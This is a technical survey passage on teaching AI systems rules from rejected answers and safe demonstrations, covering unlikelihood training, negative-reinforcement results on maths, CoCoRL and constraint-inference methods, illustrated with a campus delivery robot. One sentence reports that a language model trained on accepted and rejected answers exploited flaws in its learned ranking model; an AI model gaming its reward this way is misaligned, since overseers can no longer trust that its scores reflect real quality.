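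Much of the improvement seems to have come from skill the models already had. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.8% to 35.8% when it answered without a separate reasoning phase. The original model had already scored 75.8% with one. The trained model also used words such as "wait", which often indicate that it is checking its work, about twice as often as before. A random Wikipedia passage worked nearly as well as the careless instruction, so the model can apparently benefit without a description of any particular mistake.

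No one appears to have tested the gate on prohibitions that people supply. A designer could do this by comparing the probability of each word in a rejected answer with and without an instruction to break the rule.

### Training on rejected answers alone

Recent experiments found large gains from training a model only on its bad answers. These gains would be unexpected if rejection could not teach skill, and the reason for them matters for what unskilled people can teach.

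Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, minimise the logarithm of a rejected answer's probability, the second penalty in the table above. This penalty pushes hardest on tokens that are already rare and never stops pushing, so it needs a counterweight. Their objective for rejected answers is

$$\max_{\pi}\ -\log \pi(y^{-})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

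where y⁻ is the rejected answer, π_ref is the model before training, and the last term measures how far the new model has moved from it.

The weight λ must be chosen carefully. Suppose the strong chatbot's only rejected answer is "cross the lawn". When λ is 1.67, the best solution is the original model with that answer removed, which recommends the path 75% of the time and the fountain 25%. With a smaller λ, the objective has no maximum, because making the lawn answer less likely always raises the score. With λ = 2, the best solution recommends the path 60% of the time, the fountain 20% and the lawn 20%. A tie strong enough to preserve the model's language can therefore also preserve some of the forbidden output.

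The experiments confirmed that the tie was necessary. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had a language model with 2 billion parameters write four answers to each of 500,000 prompts. A second model, trained on human preferences, ranked the answers, and the bottom two were treated as rejected. Training on only the rejected answers improved the language model's scores when λ was large enough. On simulated control tasks, training without the tie could quickly collapse.

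Using accepted and rejected answers together was faster, but the language model also exploited flaws in the ranking soonest. In a block-stacking task, a policy that imitated a mixture of good and bad recordings earned a reward of 24. Imitating only the accepted recordings gave 27, while imitating all of them and moving away from the rejected ones gave 77. All three methods together gave 93. The labels came from a learned estimate of how well each action would turn out, so the experiment did not test unskilled raters.

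In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and a program checked the answers. One version learned only from its correct attempts and another only from its wrong ones. The researchers then measured how often each version solved a problem on a single try, and how often it succeeded at least once in 256 tries. The second measure falls if a model keeps repeating the same approach.

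| Training | MATH test, one try | MATH test, 256 tries | AIME 2025, one try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with a standard method (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, with correct attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

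On the MATH test, the model that learned only from its mistakes became almost as accurate as the best of the others, and its answers stayed as varied as before. The model that learned only from its successes solved fewer problems than the untrained model when given 256 tries at each. The AIME results are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% is only two more problems solved.

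The model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its probability, stayed close to the original level when it was trained only on wrong attempts, but fell quickly when it was trained only on correct ones. Rewarding one correct solution takes probability from every alternative, including other correct solutions, while penalising a wrong one leaves those alternatives in place. The analysis uses p itself as the penalty, the third in the table above, so tokens the model is nearly certain of hardly change. Training on a problem also stops once the model no longer gets it wrong.

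This differs from the chatbot example, where rejecting the lawn concentrated probability on a single answer, because the program rejected every wrong answer. If rejecting one wrong answer made another more likely, the program could reject that one when the model next produced it. For the weak chatbot, such a program would reject the lawn and then the fountain, leaving the paved path. The newcomer marks only violations, so they would stop after the lawn and leave the chatbot recommending the fountain.

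The program had the correct solutions, so its rejections contained much more information than a prohibition does. The training still relied on the model's existing ability. Beforehand, the model could solve 97% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 tries. A second model had scored 94.5% on the same test before this training when it was given a separate period of reasoning. After training only on wrong attempts, it reached 94.0% without that period. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method refines existing knowledge more than it teaches new behaviour.

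If a model almost never produces the right answer, rejecting a wrong one does little to make the right one more likely. If the competent answer in the chatbot example had started at 0.0001, with the lawn still at 0.6, its gradient would have been only −0.00015. Positive examples help in such cases. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) reports that in a simulated navigation task, a learner trained only on negative feedback improved slowly, and that adding positive feedback gave better results.

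### What a rater who cannot write good answers adds

By marking the chatbot's answers, the newcomer tells it which of its own likely answers are forbidden. Her detour stays out of the training data, as it did when she blocked the parcel robot.

Ordinary users already give this kind of feedback. In their third experiment, Adolphs and colleagues used about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad. The original model scored 14.9 on a measure of word overlap with human replies, and the score rose to 17.5 after unlikelihood training and 17.8 after CRINGE. The training also used the replies marked as good, so the ones marked as bad may account for only part of the improvement.

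A rater's marks are most useful on answers the model is likely to give. Under the unlikelihood loss, a forbidden answer with probability 0.001 produces a gradient of only 0.001, so the newcomer would achieve little by inventing outlandish violations. She should also reject answers because they break a rule, not because they seem clumsy or unfamiliar. This is easier if she can label harm and helpfulness separately.

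Mistakenly rejecting a permitted answer can make a forbidden one more likely. Suppose she wrongly believes that the paved path is closed to visitors and rejects the strong chatbot's competent answer. The gradient is then −0.26 on the lawn and −0.04 on the fountain, so the lawn, which is forbidden, gains the most probability. If she later rejects the lawn as well, only the fountain can gain probability.

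## What people did safely: permission from unskilled demonstrations

So far the newcomer has taught by objecting. She blocked the robot at the edge of the lawn and marked the chatbot's bad answers. Her own walks are useful too, provided the robot knows that she keeps the rules. Someone who keeps the rules did these things, so they are allowed. This inference needs no skill in the demonstrator, because a person who takes 20 minutes over a 12-minute walk is as good a witness about the ground she covered as anyone else. (Inferring that something is forbidden because she did not do it is much riskier, since she may not have known the way.)

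### One step at a time

Under a strict prohibition, a demonstrator who never breaks the rule has a total cost of zero. Costs are never negative, so each step she took must also have zero cost and is therefore allowed. The robot may take any of those steps in the same situation, any number of times.

This already lets the robot do better than she did. If her wrong turn took her away from the fountain and back to it six minutes later, the robot can skip the loop and arrive in 14 minutes, using only steps she took. It can also join the first half of her walk to the second half of someone else's.

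Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, build a training method on this idea. Their learner may use only combinations of state and action that appear in the safe demonstrations:

$$\operatorname{supp}(d_{\pi})\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(d_S)$$

As in ContraDICE, d is the share of time spent on each combination, here by the learner (π) or the safe demonstrators (S), and supp is the set of combinations whose share is above zero. The condition limits where the learner may act but not how often, so it doesn't push the learner to copy the demonstrators' slow habits. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) makes a related inference and looks for forbidden states only among those that no demonstrator visited.

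Going step by step has two drawbacks. The robot is not allowed to use a stretch of the paved path that nobody walked, and the arithmetic does not cover rules about averages or totals, where a step that is harmless once may break the rule if repeated ten times.

### Mixing safe behaviour

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, deal with rules about averages. Their method is called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning, or CoCoRL. It describes each policy by its average features:

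$$\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The vector f(s, a) contains numerical features of one step, such as whether the robot is blocking a path, and γ is the usual discount on later steps. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are these averages, one per feature. CoCoRL assumes that every rule sets a limit ξ on a weighted sum of the averages, with weights φ. It does not require the weights, the limits, the number of rules or the demonstrators' goals.

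Three people each steer the parcel robot for many hours. The first feature is the average number of parcels delivered per hour, and the second is the average number of minutes per hour that the robot blocks a cycle path. (This example does not use the discount γ.) One person leaves the robot parked at the gate, which gives the point (0, 0). Another averages 4 parcels and 1 minute of blocking per hour, and the third averages 2 parcels and 3 minutes. The university allows at most 3 minutes of blocking per hour, but the robot is not given this limit.

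The point (2, 1) is a mixture of the three:

$$0.4\,(0,0)+0.4\,(4,1)+0.2\,(2,3)=(2,1)$$

The robot could reach it by drawing lots each hour and copying the first person 40% of the time, the second 40% and the third 20%. It could also deliver two parcels every hour with one minute of blocking. Both are safe, because the rule depends only on the averages. In general, if two policies respect a limit, so does any mixture that gives the first a weight of λ:

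$$\phi\cdot\big[\lambda\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_2)\big]\le\lambda\xi+(1-\lambda)\xi=\xi$$

The true safe set is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. CoCoRL therefore accepts every mixture of the demonstrations. Here, these mixtures form the triangle whose corners are the three people's points. CoCoRL's first theorem is that every policy in this set is safe. The proof does not use reward, so the demonstration that left the robot parked counts as much as the one that delivered four parcels.

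The sides of the triangle can serve as constraints for any later task. Writing x for parcels and y for minutes, they are

$$x+y\le 5,\qquad y\le 1.5x,\qquad y\ge \tfrac{x}{4}$$

None of these is the university's rule. The last one even requires the robot to block the path for a minute if it delivers four parcels, because nobody showed it how to deliver four without getting in the way.

### What low skill costs

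A good operator could deliver 6 parcels with 1 minute of blocking. The point (6, 1) obeys the rule but lies outside the triangle, so a robot rewarded for parcels delivers only 4. It delivers two fewer because the demonstrators had low skill.

The robot cannot safely close the gap by allowing itself policies outside the set. The university might have a second rule that caps deliveries at four an hour so that the porters can keep up. The recordings would be the same with or without this rule, because all three demonstrators comply with it, but (6, 1) would break it. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the set, there are rules that the policy breaks and every demonstrator keeps. Without further assumptions, no larger set is guaranteed to be safe.

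The robot's best choice in the triangle is exactly what the second person did. When the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the best point is always a corner, and every corner is a demonstration, so CoCoRL can pick the best demonstrator for a new goal but cannot do better than she did.

Designers can do better if they know what the rules are about. If they are sure that no rule limits deliveries, they can leave parcels out of the features used for the constraints and keep only minutes of blocking, for which the demonstrations cover everything from 0 to 3. The point (6, 1) is then inside the set, and a robot that can find a good route by itself delivers six parcels. The demonstrators' low skill no longer limits the robot's deliveries, but if the porters' rule does exist, the robot will break it. Similarly, if designers leave out travel time on the way to the library, the newcomer's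 20 minutes set no limit on the robot.

Sometimes the equipment limits what a person can demonstrate. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) give the example of a joystick that moves a robot arm only in a flat plane, although the arm can also move up and down. If height were one of the features, CoCoRL would keep the arm in that plane. Their own method infers which states mark progress on the task and lets the robot reach them by movements that nobody demonstrated, but without the assurance that a person following the rules has made those movements.

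*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes how a learner that judges whole trips can become too cautious as trips get longer. If it multiplies the probabilities that each step is safe, a trip of 100 steps at 95% each scores only 0.6%. High rewards can cause the opposite error by drawing the learner through states that may be unsafe. The paper's algorithm judges each step separately and tries to keep the value of an unfamiliar step below that of the nearest demonstrated one, which encourages a robot that has strayed to return to familiar states. The method needs a known reward and practice in the environment, and it offers no guarantee like CoCoRL's.

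### When more demonstrations help

Safety holds from the first demonstration, but good performance needs more. Lindner and colleagues first consider demonstrators who are perfectly skilled, each at a goal drawn from the same range as the learner's future goals. A perfect demonstrator usually ends up at a corner of the true safe set, so with enough of them the learner sees every corner that matters. If the true set has at most N corners, the chance of losing any reward is at most δ after

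$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}$$

demonstrations. For five corners and a 5% chance, that is 459. The number of corners can grow very fast with the number of features.

A further theorem allows for mistakes by applying the Boltzmann model to whole policies, except that demonstrators never pick a forbidden one. This is close to a mathematical portrait of the newcomer, since β sets her skill and no value of β makes her step on the grass. With d features, the theorem requires

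$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log\big(1-e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)}\big)}$$

The formula oddly implies that more skilled people have to give more demonstrations. With four features, γ = 0.9 and the same N and δ as before, it requires about 250 demonstrations when β is 0.1 and about 13,700 when β is 0.2. When β is zero, the required number is zero, which cannot be right. The proof treats a probability density as if it were the probability of hitting a corner exactly. The weaker conclusion that the lost reward shrinks towards zero should still hold, because people whose choices are spread over the whole safe set will eventually come close to each corner.

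Real beginners don't spread their choices like that. The newcomer takes the same wrong turn every day, and an operator who cannot manage more than four parcels will never show six. Variety helps, and unskilled people can supply it if someone gives them different errands. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) have the learner choose the errand by picking the start and goal that should reveal the most about an unknown constraint, then asking for a demonstration. On tasks that included a seven-joint robot arm, this gave more accurate constraints than picking starts and goals at random.

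### Why inferring a reward can be unsafe

Lindner and colleagues prove that inverse reinforcement learning, a seemingly simpler way to use the same recordings, can fail even with a perfect demonstrator. Their example has one state and two actions, which could be the two doors of the library. To keep both doors clear, the rule allows each at most half of the robot's trips, so the only permitted policy is to choose each door half the time. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must value the doors equally, but then using the east door every time is also optimal, and it breaks the rule.

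Adding a shared penalty to each demonstrator's own reward does not solve the problem. One demonstrator is indifferent between the doors, while another gains a point from using the west one. An even split is optimal for the first only if the penalty is the same for both doors, and for the second only if it is one point higher on the west door, so no shared penalty can make an even split optimal for both demonstrators.

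These proofs concern limits on averages. For a strict prohibition, a large enough penalty would work if the learner could infer one.

### Grids and crossroads

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with reward inference and with an idealised form of imitation, which had perfect copies of the demonstrators' policies and used the best one for each new goal. They ran the first tests on 10 by 10 grids with 20 goal squares, 10 restricted squares and limits on how often the learner could enter the restricted squares, and repeated them with 100 random seeds. To test CoCoRL and the alternatives in a changed environment, they recorded demonstrations on a grid where 20% of moves went in a random direction, then tested on one where every move went as intended.

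The second set of tests used a driving simulator in which a car turns left, turns right or goes straight on at a crossroads. In the new-goal test, the learner saw only left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In the changed-environment test, it learned among defensive drivers and was then tested among aggressive ones.

| Method | Same goals and environment | New goals | Changed environment |
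|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoRL | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Reward inference | Often unsafe | Often unsafe | Often unsafe |
| Best demonstrated policy | Safe | Safe, but much worse than CoCoRL at driving | Unsafe |

On the grids, CoCoRL approached the best safe performance as demonstrations accumulated. Reward inference remained unsafe even when the algorithm knew the demonstrators' true rewards. In the simulator, reward inference usually avoided crashes because crashes also lowered the reward, but it violated speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the goal. Imitation failed in the changed environment because a policy that was safe among defensive drivers may not be safe among aggressive ones. CoCoRL carries over the limits and looks for a new policy that meets them.

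CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the safe set was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car defaulted to standing still before the crossroads, which earned no reward. Every policy it did find there was safe. The driving results come from only five random seeds.

The car could learn to go straight on from demonstrations of left and right turns because the constraint features did not measure skill. The simulator recorded nine features, including the direction taken and the speed, but CoCoRL used only four: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. The researchers note that with all nine, it would have needed more, and more varied, demonstrations to learn that the other five were harmless.

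Programs, not people, produced the demonstrations by optimising different rewards within the true limits, so the demonstrators differed in their goals and preferences but were not beginners. The limits were also loose, allowing collisions in up to 5% of steps. The theorem also covers strict prohibitions, because a mixture of collision-free demonstrations is itself collision-free, but these experiments did not test one. Seo and colleagues had people steer a real mobile robot by remote control, and their learner substantially outperformed the alternatives at navigation.

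### Demonstrators who break the rules

Everything so far assumes that the demonstrators keep the rules. If a student delivers 6 parcels an hour but blocks the cycle path for 4 minutes, CoCoRL accepts (6, 4) as a new corner, and a robot rewarded for parcels will choose it. A student at (1, 4) would do less damage, because the robot would have no reason to copy someone who delivers so little. Such mistakes become more likely as the number of demonstrators grows. If each demonstrator has a 1% chance of an unnoticed violation, there is an 87% chance of at least one among 200 demonstrators.

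Chance can have the same effect. A robot that records the third operator only during a bad hour, with 5 minutes of blocking, will take 5 minutes per hour as her average and accept policies that exceed the limit. Recording her for longer reduces the error, but halving it takes about four times as much recording. Strict prohibitions avoid this problem because someone who never breaks the rule shows no violation in any hour.

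People may also be allowed to do things that the robot is not. A gardener can cross the lawn to reach a flower bed without breaking a rule, but a robot that learns from her will conclude that it can cross too.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, drop the assumption that everyone complies. Their learner has a large collection of recordings with varying amounts of rule-breaking and a small set that someone has marked as bad. It learns a cost for each step such that the marked recordings tend to have higher totals than the others:

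$$P(\text{marked costs more})=\frac{e^{C_{\text{marked}}}}{e^{C_{\text{marked}}}+e^{C_{\text{other}}}}$$

Some of the unmarked recordings are bad too, but their total cost is lower on average, and in the experiments this difference was enough. The learner then imitates the large collection while keeping its own expected cost below a limit. On simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks, it outperformed the best earlier method by a factor of nearly 2.8. But the method assumes that the recordings in the collection show the task done well. If beginners supplied them, the learner would copy their clumsiness.

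*SafeMIL* (2025) learns a cost from similar data, which contains no rewards or costs, and uses that learned cost to decide which unmarked behaviour to copy. Both methods need examples of violations, and neither has CoCoRL's guarantee.

### Rules that the features miss

CoCoRL can also be unsafe when all its demonstrators behave perfectly. Suppose one person passes 2 metres to the left of a flower bed in the middle of a path, and another passes 2 metres to the right. If the only feature is the robot's average sideways position, an even mixture of the two routes has a value of zero. Driving straight through the flowers has the same value, so CoCoRL treats it as safe. The theorem doesn't apply because "stay out of the flower bed" is not a limit on average position. Adding a feature for time spent among the flowers would fix this, but someone has to think of adding it.

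The safest choice of features is to count visits to every combination of state and action. Liu and colleagues point out that a limit on average cost is always linear in these frequencies, so these features can represent any such limit. But a 10 by 10 grid with five actions then has 500 features. Any combination that no demonstrator used has a frequency of zero in every mixture, so the robot is not allowed to use it either. This makes the robot too cautious, but a shorter list of features may leave out the one that matters.

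Language models already contain features that nobody had to write down. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) extends CoCoRL's geometry to a model's internal state, a long list of numbers that the model computes while reading and writing. The method learns several flat boundaries around the safe region and, if a reply is about to leave it, shifts the internal state back inside. This made attacks on the models less successful without reducing their general knowledge. Constructing all the mixtures exactly is impractical with so many features, so the method learns the boundaries from examples labelled safe or unsafe. The labellers don't need to be able to write good answers, but the method needs unsafe examples as well as safe ones.

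Flat boundaries may also have the wrong shape. In tests on three language models, Chen and colleagues' flat boundaries classified 91%, 91% and 84% of cases correctly, compared with 97%, 93% and 88% for an ordinary neural network of similar size, whose boundaries can curve. Better features may remove much of the difference. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) first translated a model's internal state into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Two was then the best number of flat boundaries for 12 of 14 categories of harm, with accuracies mostly between 95% and 99%. Cone-shaped boundaries tended to do better where the harmful examples pointed in similar directions. These tests did not include attacks designed to evade the boundaries.

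Other methods learn curved constraints without any examples of violations, but they need a more skilled demonstrator. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) requires a known reward and demonstrators who come within a set amount of the best permitted performance. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, also assume a known reward, and demonstrators whose behaviour no small permitted change could improve. Their algorithm looks for small changes that would have earned more reward and treats them as evidence of a constraint. If it learned from the newcomer, it could wrongly conclude that the university forbids every easy improvement to her walk.

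## What people did not do: inferring a prohibition from a shortcut not taken

The librarian knows every route on campus. Each morning she walks from the main gate to the library by the paved path, which takes 12 minutes, although crossing the lawn would take only 10. Her walks show that the path is allowed and suggest that the lawn is not, because someone who wants to save time probably has a reason for never taking a quicker route she knows.

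This second inference works only if the demonstrator is good at the task. The newcomer, who takes 20 minutes, passes up both the lawn and the paved path. A robot that assumed she was a skilled walker would conclude that both routes contain something forbidden, which is true only of the lawn.

Inferring a prohibition also requires knowing the demonstrators' goal, which here is to spend as few minutes as possible. Without it, the robot cannot identify which unused routes were better than the ones they took.

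### Treating every cheaper route as a violation

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this inference into an algorithm for robots. The algorithm is given how the robot can move, where each trip starts and ends, and the criterion for comparing routes, such as length. It uses the demonstrations to infer which region is forbidden.

The algorithm first marks every place on a demonstrated route as allowed. It then looks for more efficient routes between the same two points that the robot could physically follow. There are usually too many to list, so it samples them using a procedure called hit-and-run. It starts with one of these routes and repeatedly changes it in a random direction by a random amount, without leaving the set of more efficient routes. In the long run, every route in the set is equally likely to turn up.

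Each sampled route counts as a violation. If the demonstrator always takes the cheapest permitted route, a cheaper one must break a rule somewhere. The algorithm divides the area into cells and gives each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. It then searches for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstrated route}}O(z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper route}}O(z)\ge 1$$

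for all the routes at once.

A shortcut that crosses many cells provides little information, because any of them could be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues therefore also alter short stretches of a demonstrated route and keep the rest fixed. The librarian, for instance, walks round a corner of the lawn. She could have shortened her route by cutting across one square of grass at that corner and keeping the rest the same. She has shown that all the other squares on this shorter route are allowed, so the one on the corner must be forbidden.

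In the smallest example, a demonstrator crosses a 5-by-5 grid while avoiding a U-shaped forbidden region. Each of the 25 squares could be forbidden or allowed, so at the start there are 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible regions.

| Demonstrations | Regions that fit the demonstrations | Regions that also fit the cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
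| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight squares remain that nobody has entered, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 possible forbidden regions. The shortcuts people did not take reduce these to three. An untaken shortcut can show that some square on it is forbidden but never that a square is allowed, so the region containing all eight unvisited squares always fits. The other two regions each leave out a different square. Six squares are therefore certainly forbidden, and so is at least one of the remaining two. No errand on this grid has a shortcut that passes through just one of those two squares, so the method cannot determine which of the three regions is correct.

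### Why only the edge can be learned

On larger maps, most of a forbidden region stays uncertain. Chou and colleagues proved that if a robot moves at most Δx per step, the learner can be sure only of forbidden points within Δx of the region's boundary. To prove that a point is forbidden, the learner needs a better route than the one taken, on which it knows every other point to be allowed. The points just before and after the forbidden one are therefore allowed, which puts it within one step of allowed ground. If the recording is continuous, the learner can identify only the boundary itself.

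A route through the middle of the lawn also crosses the grass at its edge. Once the robot has learned that the edge is forbidden, that fully explains why nobody takes the route, so the robot learns nothing about the middle. This hardly matters for a robot on wheels, which would have to cross the edge to reach the middle, but it matters for a delivery drone, which could land there directly.

A walk is evidence of a rule only where following the rule makes the walk longer, so the librarian's walk doesn't provide evidence about even the whole edge of the lawn. When she walks beside the long, straight side, she is already taking the shortest route between two points on the path. Stepping onto the grass beside her would not shorten her walk, so the walk is no evidence about whether that grass is off limits.

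A learner can infer much more from a demonstration when places are described by the right feature. In another simulation, a robot had to cross hilly ground without entering slopes steeper than 0.05, where it would slip. The learner grouped places by steepness instead of position and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration, though this required someone to know that steepness mattered.

The method can also infer prohibitions that don't exist. In an experiment with a robot that steered like a car, some more efficient routes passed through both the forbidden region and permitted ground that no demonstration had covered, and the algorithm marked part of that permitted ground as forbidden. Further demonstrations there can correct such errors, because the algorithm discards an inferred violation when a demonstrated route contradicts it. The algorithm can also allow for less skilled demonstrators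 if someone sets a bound on how far they fall short.

### The most surprising absence

When several forbidden regions fit the evidence, the learner needs a way to choose among them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They apply the Boltzmann model to whole routes:

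$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

Here ξ is a permitted route, R(ξ) is its total reward, and Z is the sum of the numerators over all permitted routes. A forbidden route has a probability of zero. Forbidding a route that nobody took makes Z smaller, which raises the probability of every route that people did take. The effect is largest for routes that the model expected people to use. The best constraint is therefore

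$$C^{*}=\arg\max_{C}\ P_M(\Xi_C^{-})\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\cap\Xi_C^{-}=\emptyset$$

where M is the task without the unknown rule, Ξ_C⁻ is the set of routes that constraint C would rule out, and D is the set of demonstrations. The formula picks the constraint that removes the most expected behaviour without removing any observed behaviour.

Suppose the campus has a third route, a service road that takes 25 minutes and is open to everyone. The robot records the librarian on ten mornings, always on the paved path. It assumes that β is 0.5 per minute.

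| | No rule | Lawn forbidden | Lawn and service road forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the lawn (10 minutes) | 73.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of taking the paved path (12 minutes) | 26.9% | 99.85% | 100% |
| Chance of taking the service road (25 minutes) | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0 |
| Chance of ten walks on the path | 1 in 500,000 | 98.5% | 100% |

If the lawn is forbidden, the demonstrators' avoidance of it is expected rather than an extraordinary coincidence. But forbidding the service road as well improves the fit a little more, even though no such rule exists. Every unused route adds something to Z, so a search that may forbid any combination of places and actions will always end up forbidding everything the demonstrators did not do. The parcel robot would then treat each of the librarian's habits as a rule.

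Scobee and Sastry avoid this with a greedy algorithm that adds one simple constraint at a time, each forbidding a place, an action or a feature. The algorithm discards any candidate that a demonstration violates, then calculates what share of the expected routes each remaining candidate would remove. It adds the one with the largest share, recalculates the expected routes, and repeats. It stops when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence between the observed and expected routes by less than a set threshold. On the campus, forbidding the lawn reduces this divergence by 1.31, and forbidding the service road as well would reduce it by only a further 0.0015. With Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, the algorithm forbids only the lawn.

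Adding constraints greedily may miss the best combination, but the chosen constraints always remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a grid of 9 by 9 squares, with 100 simulated trips from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. It correctly identified constraints on features, actions and places. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the bottom right would make that move anyway. False constraints became more common with fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold. (The researchers also tried the method on 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle.)

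Missing the diagonal ban does no harm on that trip, but a robot sent from the bottom right to the top left would break it at once. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations of many tasks to learn the constraints that the tasks share. For example, a kitchen robot must not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The method was meant to correct the opposite error, forbidding everything the expert did not do. Demonstrations of varied tasks should help with both errors. A courier who uses the service road shows that it is allowed, and someone who has a reason to move up and to the left but avoids it provides evidence of a ban.

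The method also discards any constraint that even one demonstration breaks, so a single student who crosses the lawn cancels the evidence from a hundred people who walk round it. Its formula for the probability of a route is exact only when actions have predictable results. Liu and colleagues treat inference in predictable and random environments as separate branches of the field.

### From grids to neural networks

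Checking constraints one by one is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any angle. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of candidate constraints with a neural network. For each state and action, the network outputs a number ζ between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 means "allowed".

Training alternates between two steps. First, the learner practises the task and finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible while avoiding what the network currently forbids. Then the network compares the learner's behaviour with the demonstrations and changes in the direction

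$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\zeta(\tau_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big]$$

where τ₁ to τ_N are the demonstrations, π is the learner's policy, and ζ(τ) is the product of ζ over all the steps in τ. The first term raises ζ on what the demonstrators did, and the second lowers it on what the learner does. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel. The learner therefore discovers the shortcuts by taking them in a simulator, and the network forbids those that the demonstrators left alone. An extra penalty keeps ζ close to 1 where possible, to discourage needless constraints.

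Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a river that has two bridges. The nearer bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator has no lion, so the learner first takes the nearer bridge. Because the expert always takes the longer route, the learner then learns to avoid the nearer bridge, without knowing why.

The experts in their experiments were trained programs. Two simulated robots, one with four legs and one with two, could get more reward by running backwards, but a hidden limit on their position ruled this out. The new method and a version of an established imitation method both matched the expert's performance on each robot. The researchers then gave the constraints each method had learned from the four-legged robot to two other robots, one with a different task and one with two disabled legs. These robots performed at expert level only with the new method's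 constraints. With the imitation method's constraints, they broke no rules but got less reward than robots trained without constraints, which suggests that the imitation method's constraints ruled out far too much.

To choose the most informative errands, Qiu and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, usually shortened to KKT, which hold at any solution that no small permitted change can improve. Let g be a function that is negative on permitted ground, zero at the boundary and positive on forbidden ground. Leaving out the physics of the robot, the main conditions are

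$$\nabla r=\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda g=0$$

The walker's reward r increases fastest in the direction ∇r. If she could still gain by moving that way and does not, a boundary must be holding her back with strength λ. Away from any boundary, λ is zero. The conditions therefore show where a demonstration meets an unknown boundary and which way that boundary faces.

The learner fits a statistical model to these contact points and draws several boundaries consistent with them. On each boundary it finds the point where the model is least certain, then chooses a start and a goal so that the best route between them should touch that point. On the campus, it would choose walks round the corners of the lawn rather than along its straight sides. With a simulated quadcopter, the resulting constraints classified 99.2% of test points correctly, compared with 94.2% when starts and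 goals were chosen at random. An optimiser generated the simulated demonstrations, so each one came as close to the limit as it should, but a person who stays well clear of the lawn would provide no contact point.

### Generating the shortcut from a model

Anwar and colleagues' learner must try shortcuts to discover them, which is unacceptable if a violation could hurt someone. Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT, tries them only in a model that predicts how the robot will move and is trained entirely on safe demonstrations.

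The learner takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and makes 64 altered versions of its actions. It uses the model to predict where each version would lead. Then it scores the result:

$$J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}r(x_h,u_h)+\gamma^{H}\hat V(x_H)$$

Here x_h and u_h are the state and action at step h, H is 24, and V̂ estimates the reward still to come after the last step. Without V̂, a version could score well by gaining a little reward at first, even if it left the robot in a hopeless position. The learner keeps every version that scores higher than the demonstrated actions and trains a neural network to treat those versions as forbidden.

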